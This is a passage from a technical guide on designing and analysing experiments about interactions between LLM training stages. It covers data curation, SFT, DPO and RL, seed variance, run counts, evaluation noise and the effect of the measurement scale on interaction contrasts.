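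Wang and colleagues argue for tuning settings separately for each dataset, because that is how developers build finished models. Lambert and colleagues likewise found that the better learning rate for DPO differed between two preference mixes. But tuning means choosing the best of several noisy scores, and the best score rises with the number of attempts even if the settings are equally good. A cell with ten attempts therefore has an advantage over a cell with three. Only two of the four cells have DPO settings to tune, so tuning them also inflates the measured benefit of preference training as a whole. It distorts the interaction if it raises one dataset's DPO score more than the other's. Most of this advantage disappears if each DPO cell gets the same number of attempts and the final scores come from new runs on benchmarks not used for tuning.

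Wang and colleagues also propose a test for pretraining data that takes less compute, in which the developer trains small models at a very low learning rate. Across 23 data recipes, the resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking of tuned 1-billion-parameter models. This helps a developer pick a dataset, but a method that preserves only the order of scores can't measure an interaction, which depends on the sizes of the differences between them.

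Tuning each cell raises a further problem when two cells share a stage. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) warns that high scores after SFT can be a misleading guide to the outcome of later reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues similarly found that five passes of SFT gave the best start for DPO, but reinforcement learning from that checkpoint scored 9.1 percent lower, in relative terms, than from the three-pass checkpoint. A developer who tunes SFT for the final score might therefore choose one SFT model for the SFT-only cell and a different one as the start for DPO. The difference between those cells would then no longer be the effect of preference training. Tuning SFT on its own score avoids this by giving both cells the same SFT model, but it may understate what the full recipe could reach.

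### What to hold equal when a filter shrinks the data

Suppose a developer has 100,000 SFT examples with an average of 400 tokens each, and a filter keeps 60,000 with an average of 500. Each training step uses 100 examples. The developer can make the comparison fair in several ways:

| Held equal | Original data | Curated data |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data | 100,000 examples once: 40 million tokens, 1,000 steps | 60,000 examples once: 30 million tokens, 600 steps |
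| Training steps | 100,000 examples once: 40 million tokens, 1,000 steps | 60,000 examples 1.67 times: 50 million tokens, 1,000 steps |
| Examples | Random 60,000 examples once: 24 million tokens, 600 steps | 60,000 examples once: 30 million tokens, 600 steps |
| Tokens | Random 75,000 examples once: 30 million tokens, 750 steps | 60,000 examples once: 30 million tokens, 600 steps |

Training both models for the same number of passes over their data shows the effect of applying the filter and changing nothing else, including the saving in compute. But the curated model then gets 40 percent fewer updates. If that leaves it undertrained, DPO may have more to correct, and the contrast will rise for a reason unrelated to the quality of the examples. Training both models for the same number of steps avoids this by repeating the curated examples, which the model may then start to memorise.

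Training the baseline on a random subset of the original data, equal in size to the filtered set, tests the selection itself. But the baseline then loses examples that a developer without a filter would have used. Whether to match the number of examples or tokens depends on the loss. Lambert and colleagues sum the loss over tokens, so a long response counts for more than a short one, and it is natural to match tokens. If the loss gives every example the same weight, matching examples makes more sense.

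Li and colleagues removed the prompts that their SFT model solved in all or none of eight attempts. Reinforcement learning on the remaining prompts reached 16.0 percent accuracy, compared with 18.8 percent on the full data. They attribute the drop to the loss of useful examples. Training on a random subset of the same size would have shown whether accuracy fell because the remaining prompts were worse than average or only because there were fewer of them. The filter also depends on which prompts the SFT model can solve, so a different SFT model would have left a different set.

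Matching conditions at one training stage can create differences at another. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a small model to write sonnets. When SFT and DPO used the same sonnets, DPO raised a text-similarity score by 0.19 points, to 41.94. When the prompts were split between the stages, DPO raised the score by 0.28 points but only to 41.74, because it started from a lower-scoring SFT model. The split gave DPO new prompts but left SFT with less training data.

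Preference training also adds computation that the SFT-only cells do not receive. To separate the effect of the preferences from the effect of more training, a developer needs a control with extra SFT on the chosen responses. In the pair-filtering experiment, the amount of computation differs between algorithms. Lambert and colleagues needed about 28 hours on two servers for PPO and about 4 hours on one for DPO, so PPO used roughly fourteen times as much server time on the same amount of data.

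### Order effects

An order effect, unlike an interaction contrast, compares only models that received both components, but in different orders. For example, *SRFT* (2025) reports that SFT after reinforcement learning gave worse results on every benchmark than SFT before it.

Sun and colleagues ran enough sequences to calculate both quantities. They gave each model one or two rounds of DPO, using UltraFeedback's ready-made responses or the model's own, and measured its win rate in percent:

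| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24.59 | 8.12 |
| Ready-made responses only | 27.73 | 20.77 |
| Own responses only | 34.04 | 13.70 |
| Ready-made, then own | 40.57 | 33.28 |
| Own, then ready-made | 36.36 | about 22.2 |
| Interaction contrast, ready-made first | +3.4 | +6.9 |
| Interaction contrast, own first | −0.8 | about −4.2 |

For Zephyr, the combined gain from the two rounds is larger than the sum of their separate gains in one order and smaller in the other. The two contrasts differ by exactly the order effect, about 11 points, because the other three scores cancel. So if order matters, at least one of the two sequences is not additive. But both orders could give the same score and still fall short of the sum, so the lack of an order effect would not show that the gains add up. Llama's −0.8 is small enough to be chance. A different model writes the "own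 responses" in each sequence, so part of the order effect may come from regenerating the data.

A pretraining filter cannot come after preference training, so an experiment that combines the two can test for an interaction but not an order effect. SFT curation is a property of the SFT data, so the developer could change its position only by moving the whole SFT stage.

### A complete specification

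The following experiment tests whether DPO adds more or less after SFT on filtered examples than after SFT on randomly chosen ones. Its sizes are illustrative.

| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Starting point | One base model for all cells; SFT always comes before DPO |
| Data factor | Curated: the 60,000 examples that pass the filter, 30 million tokens. Not curated: a random sample of the same pool, also 30 million tokens |
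| Preference factor | Absent: training stops after SFT. Present: one pass of DPO on 40,000 pairs |
| Regenerated | Each SFT model writes eight responses per prompt. One judge scores them, and the best and worst form the pair |
| Matched | Two passes of SFT with the same number of tokens per step, and a loss that weights tokens equally. The same 40,000 DPO prompts, drawn at random from those where both models' responses differ in score |
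| Tuned | SFT learning rate for each dataset, judged on the SFT model's own score. DPO learning rate for each SFT model. Three candidate values each time |
| Held common | All other settings, including DPO's $\beta$ |
| Final score | Accuracy on benchmarks that played no part in tuning |
| Extra model | The curated SFT model after DPO on the other model's pairs, which gives the fixed contrast |

The preference factor includes the additional computation DPO uses, because the SFT-only cells get nothing in its place. Each SFT model serves two cells, once as it is and once as the starting point for DPO. Tanaka describes a calf-feeding trial with the same structure, where all the calves in a pen share one type of hay but each calf gets its own medical treatment. An unusually good pen would improve the results of every calf in it, and an unusually good SFT run can likewise improve the results of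 both its cells. Repeating only the DPO runs would miss the variation between SFT runs, so each repetition has to begin with a new SFT run and new preference pairs.

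## Seed variance and the number of runs needed

Scores vary with the random seed, so a contrast of −2 could come from chance alone. To judge it, a developer needs to know how much scores vary between runs and how that variation accumulates when the contrast combines four scores.

### Standard errors of the effects and the interaction

Suppose the developer trains $n$ models in each cell, all runs are independent, and scores within every cell have the same standard deviation $s$. Each cell's average score then has variance $s^2/n$. Variances add when independent quantities are added or subtracted, and multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant.

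A simple effect is the difference between two cell averages, so its variance is $2s^2/n$. A main effect uses all four averages with a weight of one half each, which gives $4 \times \tfrac14 \times s^2/n = s^2/n$. The interaction contrast uses all four at full weight, which gives $4s^2/n$. The standard errors are the square roots:

| Quantity | Standard error | With $s = 1$ and $n = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
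| Simple effect | $s\sqrt{2/n}$ | 0.71 |
| Main effect | $s/\sqrt{n}$ | 0.50 |
| Interaction contrast | $2s/\sqrt{n}$ | 1.00 |

The interaction's standard error is twice that of a main effect. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, an interaction as large as a main effect needs four times as many runs for the same relative precision, and one half as large needs sixteen times as many. Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, takes half the main effect as a reasonable default size for an interaction. If an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting the main effect, it has a 10 percent chance of detecting an interaction half that size. Statistically significant estimates of that interaction are on average more than three times its true size.

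The factor of sixteen depends on the default assumption that the interaction is half the size of the main effect. In a 2023 follow-up with the same title, Gelman gives the example of a treatment that has no effect in one group and raises the outcome by 40 in the other. The main effect is 20 and the interaction is 40, so both need the same sample size. A data filter that worked only in combination with preference training would be such a case. In the invented models of the earlier sections, the main effect is 3 for the filter and 7 for preference training, and the interaction is −2. Estimating that interaction takes 9 times as many runs as estimating the filter's main effect and 49 times as many as estimating the main effect of preference training.

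Researchers often infer an interaction because one gain is statistically significant and the other is not, without testing the difference between them. Suppose the filter adds 4 points without preference training and 2 points with it, and each gain has a standard error of 1.5. Only the first gain is significant, so a researcher might conclude that preference training weakens the filter. But the gains differ by −2 points with a standard error of 2.1, a difference that chance could easily produce. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this inference among the reasons so many underpowered studies seem to find interactions.

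### How much scores vary between seeds

Lambert and colleagues reran the SFT stage of Tülu 3 with different seeds and reported the average benchmark score of each run. The means and standard deviations below follow from their scores:

| Model | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 59.9, 60.1, 59.8, 59.8, 59.8 | 59.9 | 0.13 |
| 70 billion parameters | 71.8, 70.0, 72.6 | 71.5 | 1.33 |

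A standard deviation estimated from three runs is very imprecise. If scores are normally distributed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the larger model's standard deviation is 0.69 to 8.4. For the smaller model, which has five runs, it is 0.08 to 0.37. The larger model seems noisier under this recipe, but there are too few runs to tell whether it is five times noisier or fifty.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) report a much larger figure in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, for which they finetuned a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. After weeks of comparing training datasets, they retrained one configuration with only the seed changed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than every difference between datasets and recipes that they had been interpreting. They suspect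 that runs occasionally fail, rather than that scores scatter symmetrically, because the low run also failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41 percent of questions, compared with 10 and 3 percent in the others. Other measurements hardly changed; the median length of the model's reasoning, for example, stayed between 132 and 152 words. Seed variance therefore depends on the measurement as well as the recipe, and a developer has to estimate it for the score that will be used in the contrast.

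Measurements at other stages mostly fall between those extremes. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) pretrained 36 models from scratch to compare a data filter with two other ways of selecting text, using three seeds for each combination of method, data source and model size. The standard deviations of a seven-task average were at most 0.66 points. At that maximum, with three runs per combination, the standard error of an interaction contrast would be 0.76 points, so even this unusually thorough experiment could reliably detect only interactions above about 2 points.

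In preference training of models with 1.5 billion parameters, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found a standard deviation across seeds of 0.22 points for IPO and over 1.7 points for KTO and SimPO, all relatives of DPO. Its first results showed no variation (DPO scored 51.18 percent with each of three seeds) because the software never passed the seed to the part that orders the training examples. The experiments were then rerun with a working seed. Identical scores from different seeds are therefore a reason to check the code.

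In reinforcement learning, *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports standard deviations of about 0.45 points for GRPO, on an average over six mathematics benchmarks with 32 attempts per question. Results on a single benchmark can vary far more. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that, on the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, a new method beat GRPO by 1.15 points with one seed and 7.92 with another, using the same 4-billion-parameter base model.

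### The number of runs per cell

Suppose the developer wants an 80 percent chance of detecting an interaction of size $d$ with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. The estimate counts as significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80 percent of estimates to pass that mark, the true interaction must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in all. Setting $d = 2.80 \times 2s/\sqrt{n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

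$$n \approx \frac{4\,(1.96+0.84)^2 s^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{31.4\,s^2}{d^2}$$

The 8-billion-parameter model has a standard deviation of 0.13, so detecting an interaction of half a point takes 2.1 runs per cell, which rounds up to 3, or 12 runs in all. The 70-billion-parameter model has a standard deviation of 1.33, so detecting an interaction of 2 points takes about 14 runs per cell, or 56 in all.

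The formula treats $s$ as known, but in practice the developer estimates it from the same runs. The test therefore has to use the $t$ distribution, which requires a larger gap when there are few runs. In the first example, the chance of detecting the interaction is only about 50 percent with two runs per cell and a little over 80 percent with three. In the second example, the number of runs needed rises from 14 to 15 per cell. The correction matters most when the formula gives only two or three runs.

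A bad estimate of $s$ throws off the number of runs more than the normal approximation does. For the 70-billion-parameter model, detecting the same 2-point interaction takes 4 runs per cell if $s$ is at the lower end of its confidence interval and 550 if it is at the upper end. Three pilot runs can show that seed variance is a problem, but they are too few to determine how many runs the experiment needs.

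Kirouane and Petrocheilos did a similar calculation for an ordinary comparison of two recipes, with 90 percent power. Detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, required about 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points required about 40. They could not run that many seeds in either case. Detecting an interaction of 6.3 points would require 21 runs in each of four cells, or 84 runs in total, compared with 22 for the two-recipe comparison.

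The same arithmetic limits what a null result can show. Under the heading "Data selection does nothing", Kirouane and Petrocheilos compare training on 15,607 examples chosen for the structure of their reasoning with training on the same number chosen at random. The scores were 69.5 and 69.0, respectively. If each score came from one run and the noise was as large as in their seed test, the difference has a standard error of about 6 points. The comparison therefore could not have ruled out the advantage of more than 2 points that they had predicted, though the selection may well be useless.

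### When two cells share an SFT run

The calculation so far assumes that every cell has independent runs. When two cells share one SFT model, as in the DPO experiment specified earlier, subtracting one score from the other cancels some of the random variation from that SFT run.

To see how much, let $a_F$ be the amount by which an SFT run on data setting $F$ lands above or below its recipe's average, with variance $\sigma_a^2$. Let $\lambda$ be the fraction of this deviation that survives DPO, and $b_F$ the new noise that DPO adds, with variance $\sigma_b^2$. The two scores from one SFT run are

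$$Y_{F0} = \mu_{F0} + a_F, \qquad Y_{F1} = \mu_{F1} + \lambda a_F + b_F$$

where each $\mu$ is the average score of that cell over many runs. The gain from DPO is $\mu_{F1} - \mu_{F0} - (1-\lambda)a_F + b_F$. The interaction contrast is this gain on filtered data minus the same gain on the original data. With $n$ SFT runs per dataset, each serving two cells, its variance is

$$\frac{2}{n}\left[(1-\lambda)^2\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2\right]$$

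If the developer instead trains separate SFT models for all four cells, the variance is

$$\frac{2}{n}\left[(1+\lambda^2)\,\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2\right]$$

When $\lambda = 1$, the SFT noise cancels in the shared design and only DPO's own noise remains. When $\lambda = 0$, DPO erases the differences between SFT runs, so sharing brings no benefit. If $\lambda$ were negative, so that better SFT runs made worse starting points for DPO, sharing would increase the variance. With $\lambda = 1$, $\sigma_a = 1.33$, $\sigma_b = 1$ and an interaction of 2 points, the design with separate SFT runs needs about 18 models per cell and the shared design about 4, before the small-sample correction.

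The cancellation assumes that the carry-over is linear, that $\lambda$ and both variances are the same for the two datasets, and that DPO's noise is unrelated to the SFT run's luck. Complete cancellation also requires DPO to preserve that luck in full. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that it does. It repeated five post-training paths with three seeds on three models and found that DPO generally made the expressed preferences less sensitive to the seed. Where DPO follows SFT, the statistical model above can produce a smaller spread across seeds after DPO than before it only if $\lambda$ lies between −1 and 1. The study measured agreement with a political party's positions, so benchmark accuracy may behave differently.

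*The Illusion of Diversity* shows how much pairing can help, though it pairs runs by seed number instead of by SFT checkpoint. For its 1.5-billion-parameter models, the standard deviation was 0.46 points for GRPO and 0.60 for the rival method. If the runs were independent, the difference between the methods would have a standard deviation of about 0.76. The three paired differences were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1, with a standard deviation of only 0.17. This estimate is rough because it rests on three pairs, but runs with the same seed evidently shared much of their random variation.

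Sharing SFT runs makes the estimate of the filter's main effect noisier. A lucky SFT run on filtered data raises the scores in both filtered cells, and when $\lambda = 1$ the SFT part of the variance doubles for a given $n$. Sharing also halves the number of SFT models the developer trains, so some of the saved compute can go toward additional SFT runs.

In *TailSFT*, Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) use shared checkpoints with reinforcement learning as the second stage. They train SFT models with and without a filter that skips responses the model has already learned, then continue training each matched checkpoint with GRPO.

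With only one SFT run per dataset, extra DPO seeds average out $b_F$ but leave the term $(1-\lambda)a_F$ in the contrast. *WinDOM* (2026) ran GRPO three times from the same checkpoint, and the highest and lowest accuracies differed by only 0.4 to 0.9 points across its three benchmarks. This spread estimates only the second stage's noise. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 69.2, 67.7 and 67.2 percent for three runs from a shared starting point, and states that these runs do not measure the seed variation of the full pipeline.

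### Noise from the questions and from decoding

A single finished model's score is uncertain. The benchmark contains only some of the possible questions, and if the model picks its words at random, it can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Using more training seeds averages out the noise from training and from random word choice, but not the noise from the choice of questions, because all the models answer the same ones.

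*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that its 200 evaluation questions "do not provide 200 independent training seeds". A narrow confidence interval calculated over thousands of questions shows that one particular model beats another on such questions, but not that its recipe would win again after retraining.

For a model that answers a fraction $p$ of $N$ questions correctly, the standard error from question sampling is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, or about 1.5 points for 60 percent on 1,000 questions. Four models tested on four separate sets of 1,000 questions would give the interaction a standard error of about 3.1 points. If all four answer the same questions, the developer can calculate the contrast for each question first, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

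$$c_q = y_{11,q} - y_{10,q} - y_{01,q} + y_{00,q}$$

The interaction is the average of $c_q$ over the $N$ questions, and its standard error is the standard deviation of $c_q$ divided by $\sqrt{N}$. A question that all four models get right, or all get wrong, contributes zero, so differences in difficulty largely cancel.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the four models answer 500, 540, 580 and 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and that the shortfall comes entirely from 20 questions that each component corrects on its own. Then $c_q$ is −1 on those 20 questions and 0 on the other 980. The interaction is −2 points, with a standard error of 0.44 instead of the 3.1 obtained by treating the four scores as independent. Real models also change many answers in both directions for no evident reason, so the standard error will usually fall by less. The 0.44 covers only the variance from the choice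 of questions, and seed variance adds to it.

*CARE* (2026) measures the two sources of variation separately. It retrained its model with three seeds and scored every run on the same 300 prompts. To estimate how much the choice of prompts could change the difference between systems, it drew 10,000 new samples of 300 from those prompts, keeping the systems' results on each prompt together. Small evaluations can even rank systems incorrectly. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, mentions a 36-sample evaluation whose ranking changed when it was expanded to 500 samples.

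Decoding noise depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable one. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) finetuned models with five seeds and measured how harmful their responses were. At a temperature of 0.7, one version of a small Llama model scored from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed, a range that includes both training and decoding noise. Testing at temperature zero removes the decoding noise, but users may never run the model that way. Averaging many attempts per question reduces decoding noise while keeping the temperature realistic.

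When an evaluation set is small, the spread between seeds may have little to do with training. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports training two DPO models, which correctly ranked 65 and 74 percent of about 190 held-out preference pairs. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 4.7 points, so the 9-point gap is less than two standard errors. The second run also used a different sample of training data, which may have contributed to the gap.

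A standard deviation calculated from scores already includes decoding noise, so a developer who uses it in the power formula should not add that noise again. Noise from question sampling needs separate treatment if the claim is about a skill and not just this benchmark, and only more questions will reduce it.

### Reporting the best of several seeds

Lambert and colleagues used the best single SFT run at each size as their final SFT model. This is sensible for a release, since users want a good model, but the best run's score overestimates the recipe's average performance. The best of three draws from a normal distribution lies on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of five lies 1.16 above. At 70 billion parameters, the best run scored 1.1 points above the average of the three runs.

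As with tuning, the bias cancels out of the interaction contrast if every cell gets the same number of attempts and all cells are equally noisy. If only the cell with both components gets three attempts, because the developer intends to release that model, the bias raises the contrast by 1.1 points on average when the standard deviation is 1.33. Additive gains would then look as if they strengthened each other.

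Selection can be unintentional, since a researcher may write up a run because it went well and add more seeds later. In *CARE*, the main run won 47 percent of comparisons and all three retrained models won 45 percent. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares a variant of GRPO with the original on AIME problems. With one attempt per problem, the variant was ahead by 1.0 point in the main experiment but behind by 0.1 and 0.5 with two other seeds. With 256 attempts per problem, it was ahead in all three runs, again by the most in the main experiment (4.4 points, compared with 3.4 and 2.3). In any one such case, the main run could easily come out on top by luck. Even so, the average over all seeds, including the first, is a better estimate of what the recipe does than the main run alone.

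### DPO's change compared with its own rerun variation

Seed variance also affects claims about what DPO does inside a model. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) compared each trained model with its base model and with reruns of the same recipe. They recorded which internal features of Qwen3-1.7B tend to be active together and kept the 10,000 strongest links. They then measured the distance between two models as the proportion of their combined links that appear in only one.

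| Training, 29 steps | Distance from the base model | Distance between reruns |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.057 to 0.062 | 0.034 to 0.038 |
| DPO | 0.032 to 0.036 | 0.030 to 0.033 |

The SFT models were clearly further from the base than from each other, but two DPO models were about as far from each other as from the base. Only one of the four DPO runs at 29 steps was further from the base than any two reruns were from each other, compared with three of four at both 12 and 60 steps. Chen and colleagues had earlier inferred a trend with training length from such counts, but withdrew the claim after finding that the type of GPU used to build the feature maps could shift the result by about as much as changing the seed.

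DPO may still have had a consistent effect, because distances of that size could mask a change common to all the runs. The study measured features rather than benchmark scores, and its DPO runs used a learning rate one-tenth that of its SFT runs. Short GRPO runs changed this measure by no more than the variation between reruns, even though the model improved at its task. But a researcher who compared the base with a single DPO model could easily mistake that run's peculiarities for the effect of DPO.

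Chen and colleagues also derive a limit that needs no assumption about normal distributions. If the scores of two recipes with $n_1$ and $n_2$ runs are interchangeable, so that the labels make no difference, the probability that their ranges do not overlap at all is at most

$$\frac{2\,n_1!\,n_2!}{(n_1+n_2)!}$$

The rule can be applied to an interaction by calculating DPO's gain separately for each SFT run and comparing the gains on filtered data with those on the original data. With four SFT runs per dataset, complete separation would happen by chance at most once in 35 experiments. With three, it could happen once in 10, so no interaction, however large, would be significant at the 5 percent level on this test.

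## Benchmark ceilings and the scale on which gains are added

Even if a developer could remove all the noise, the same four scores could look additive on one scale and not on another. Suppose the baseline model answers 80 percent of a benchmark's questions correctly. The data filter and preference training each raise this to 90 percent when used alone, and the model with both scores 95 percent:

| Scale | Neither | Either one alone | Both | Interaction contrast |
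|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, in percent | 80 | 90 | 95 | −5 |
| Log of the error rate | −1.61 | −2.30 | −3.00 | 0 |
| Log-odds | 1.39 | 2.20 | 2.94 | −0.06 |

The combined gain in accuracy is 5 percentage points smaller than the sum of the separate gains. But each component halves the error rate, from 20 percent to 10 when used alone and from 10 to 5 when added to the other, so the gains add exactly on the log of the error rate. They nearly add on the log-odds scale, $\ln(p/(1-p))$ for accuracy $p$, where exact additivity would have put the combined model at 95.3 percent instead of 95.

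### What each scale assumes

Additivity in percentage points means a component corrects the same number of questions whatever else is in the recipe. In this example, the combined model would have to score 100 percent. If each component alone had reached 91 percent, the combined model would have to score 102 percent, which is impossible. A negative contrast can therefore be unavoidable near the top of a benchmark. Percentage points are still suitable for a developer who cares about how many questions the model answers correctly, for instance because each correct answer saves a customer a phone call.

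If gains add on the log of the error rate, each component removes a fixed share of the remaining errors. This would happen if the filter and preference training each corrected a random half of the errors, independently. The scale is suited to cases where failures matter most. A model that gives dangerous advice in 5 percent of conversations does about half the harm of one that does so in 10 percent, and a developer may value that halving as much as the earlier one from 20 to 10 percent.

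If gains add in log-odds, each component multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by a fixed factor. The scale treats right and wrong answers symmetrically and stretches differences near 0 and 100 percent accuracy. One percentage point corresponds to about 0.04 in log-odds at 50 percent accuracy, 0.11 at 90 percent and 0.51 at 98 percent. This makes log-odds useful for comparing gains that start from different accuracies, although the stretching may not match how hard it is to improve a model.

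The choice of scale matters little in the middle of the range. For the scores of 50, 54, 58 and 60 in the earlier example, the contrast is −2 points on one scale and −0.08 in log-odds on the other. These are almost the same size, because one point in this range equals about 0.04 in log-odds.

### GSM8K in the Tülu 3 results

GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. Lambert and colleagues report these percentages of correct answers after each training stage:

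| Model size | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| 70 billion parameters | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| 405 billion parameters | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |

The table shows how much the choice of measurement scale matters when comparing gains. DPO added 8.1 points to the 8B model's score and 2.4 to the 70B model's, or about 0.52 and 0.34 in log-odds. The larger model's gain was therefore 30 percent of the smaller model's in points, but 66 percent in log-odds. DPO removed 34 percent of the 8B model's errors and 27 percent of the 70B model's. The factors here are model size and training stage, so the table cannot show whether gains from data curation and preference training add up.

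The scale also affects how easily chance could explain the difference. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems. If the four scores were independent, problem sampling alone would give the contrast a standard error of 1.9 points, or 0.18 in log-odds. The contrast is three standard errors from zero in points but only one in log-odds. Comparing the models problem by problem would probably reduce both standard errors, while accounting for seed variance would increase them.

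RLVR did not change the 70B model's GSM8K score, so the gain is zero on any scale. Lambert and colleagues think this is probably because the model was already close to saturation at 93.5 percent. The 405B results cast some doubt on this explanation. Lambert and colleagues considered GSM8K saturated for that model too and left its problems out of the RLVR data, yet the model's score rose from 94.2 to 95.5 percent. In log-odds this gain is 0.27, the same as the 8B model's gain from RLVR, but it amounts to only about 17 problems and could be chance.

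Another possible explanation is that the 70B model had room to improve, but its training settings kept it from changing enough. It barely changed during RLVR, which Lambert and colleagues attribute to a low learning rate. The 405B run used the same learning rate, but its penalty for drifting from the starting model had a coefficient of 0.05, compared with 0.7 for the 70B run.

### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

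Psychologists have argued about this problem for decades because they often use the percentage of correct answers to study something they cannot observe, such as memory. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) imagined an experiment in which recall fell faster over time in one condition than in another. He then drew four curves that might relate the quality of the stored information to the probability of recall. The interaction remained with two of the curves, disappeared with another and reversed with the last, so the data alone could not show in which condition people forgot faster.

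An interaction is removable if some monotone (order-preserving) rescaling of the scores makes the gains additive. The GSM8K interaction is removable, but the scale would have to stretch the interval from 91.1 to 93.5 about 3.4 times as much as the interval from 76.2 to 84.3, and log-odds stretch it only 2.2 times as much. A crossover interaction is not removable, because no order-preserving rescaling can make a gain equal to a loss.

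A difference between gains can be real even if a change of scale could remove it. On IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, DPO raised the 8B model from 72.8 to 81.1 and the 70B model from 82.1 to 82.6. To make these gains equal, a scale would have to stretch the 70B model's half-point gain almost 17 times as much as the 8B model's gain. Converting the scores to log-odds still leaves unequal gains of 0.47 and 0.03. A ceiling at 82 percent is also implausible, because Meta's post-trained version of the 70B model scored 88.0.

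Loftus also worked out what a researcher can conclude from knowing only the general shape of the curve. If equal improvements in the underlying skill bring smaller and smaller gains in the score, an interaction is ambiguous only when the gains shrink toward high scores, a pattern developers usually call diminishing returns. With such a curve, gains that add in points must strengthen each other in the underlying skill. For example, scores of 80, 85, 85 and 90 have a contrast of zero in points and +0.11 in log-odds. Knowing only that the curve is S-shaped is no better than knowing that it is monotone, because an S-shaped curve bends both ways.

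With three settings per factor, some interactions are impossible to remove even though no lines cross. Loftus gives this example, here in percent:

| | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| **Medium** | 45 | 50 | 65 |
| **Low** | 10 | 35 | 55 |

Suppose a monotone rescaling made every score the sum of a row value and a column value. Then High + B would exceed Medium + C, because 70 exceeds 65, and Medium + A would exceed Low + B, because 45 exceeds 35. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling B and Medium gives High + A > Low + C. But the score for High and A is 50, and the score for Low and C is 55, so no such rescaling exists. A developer could apply this check, called double cancellation, to three strengths of filter and three amounts of preference training, which would require scores for all nine combinations.

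Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, found that the warning had had little effect. They classified 66 significant two-by-two interactions from one year of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, and only four were clearly or apparently crossovers. They put cases where a factor appears to have no effect in one setting in a borderline category. Such an interaction is removable unless that effect is exactly zero, and a ceiling can hide a small effect. The 70B model's flat GSM8K score after RLVR is such a case.

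One reviewer objected that it is useful to know that older people forget more of what they learned over a week, whatever the scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues agreed. Their criticism applies when a researcher uses the observed score to draw conclusions about the process behind it. Similarly, it can be sound to claim that the filter adds 2 fewer points on a benchmark after preference training. But the claim that preference training makes the filter less effective at teaching mathematics needs an argument about how the score reflects mathematical skill.

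Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, extended the argument to main effects by showing that rescaling can always remove the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two design. In the earlier crossover example, with scores of 50, 54, 58 and 56, the main effects are 1 point for the filter and 5 for preference training. The interaction is −3 when halved, as Yates did, to make it comparable with the main effects. Rescaling cannot remove the interaction, because it is larger in magnitude than the filter's main effect. But a scale that stretches the gap between 56 and 58 enough makes the filter's average effect negative, so whether the filter helps on average depends on the scale.

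### Floors and wrong answer keys

A floor can produce an apparent synergy. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and counts as solved only if the model gets all of them right. The baseline model gets each step right 50 percent of the time, a model with either component alone 70 percent, and a model with both 90 percent. The gains per step add exactly, so a developer who scored individual steps would find no interaction. If the steps are independent, the models solve 0.1, 2.8, 2.8 and 34.9 percent of the problems, and the contrast is +29 points. In log-odds the contrast is −0.48, because the rise from 0.1 to 2.8 percent is larger on that scale than the rise from 2.8 to 34.9 percent.

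Multiple-choice tests have a higher floor. With four options, random guessing scores about 25 percent, and converting raw scores to log-odds does not stretch differences near that level. Subtracting 25 from the percentage score and dividing by 0.75 estimates the percentage of questions the model can answer without guessing, but only if it guesses evenly among all four options on the rest.

Errors in the answer key lower the ceiling. Suppose the key is wrong for 4 percent of the questions in the example that opened this section, and every model is marked wrong on those questions. A perfect model would score 96 percent, so the four models are 16, 6, 6 and 1 points below the true ceiling. Each component alone removes 62.5 percent of the real errors. If the components acted independently, together they would leave 2.25 points of real error, but only 1 remains, so they now appear to strengthen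 each other. Scales that stretch the top of the range, such as log-odds, also magnify mistakes about where the ceiling is. Here the contrast in log-odds is +0.75 on the valid questions, compared with −0.06 for the uncorrected scores.

### Win rates against a fixed opponent

A win rate measures how often a judge prefers the model's response to an opponent's. The choice of opponent can create an interaction even if the components' gains otherwise add up. Suppose each component adds 1 to a model's strength and, as in the standard Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, the log-odds of winning equal the difference in strength between the model and its opponent.

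| Opponent | Neither | Either one alone | Both | Contrast in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As strong as the baseline | 50.0 | 73.1 | 88.1 | −8.1 |
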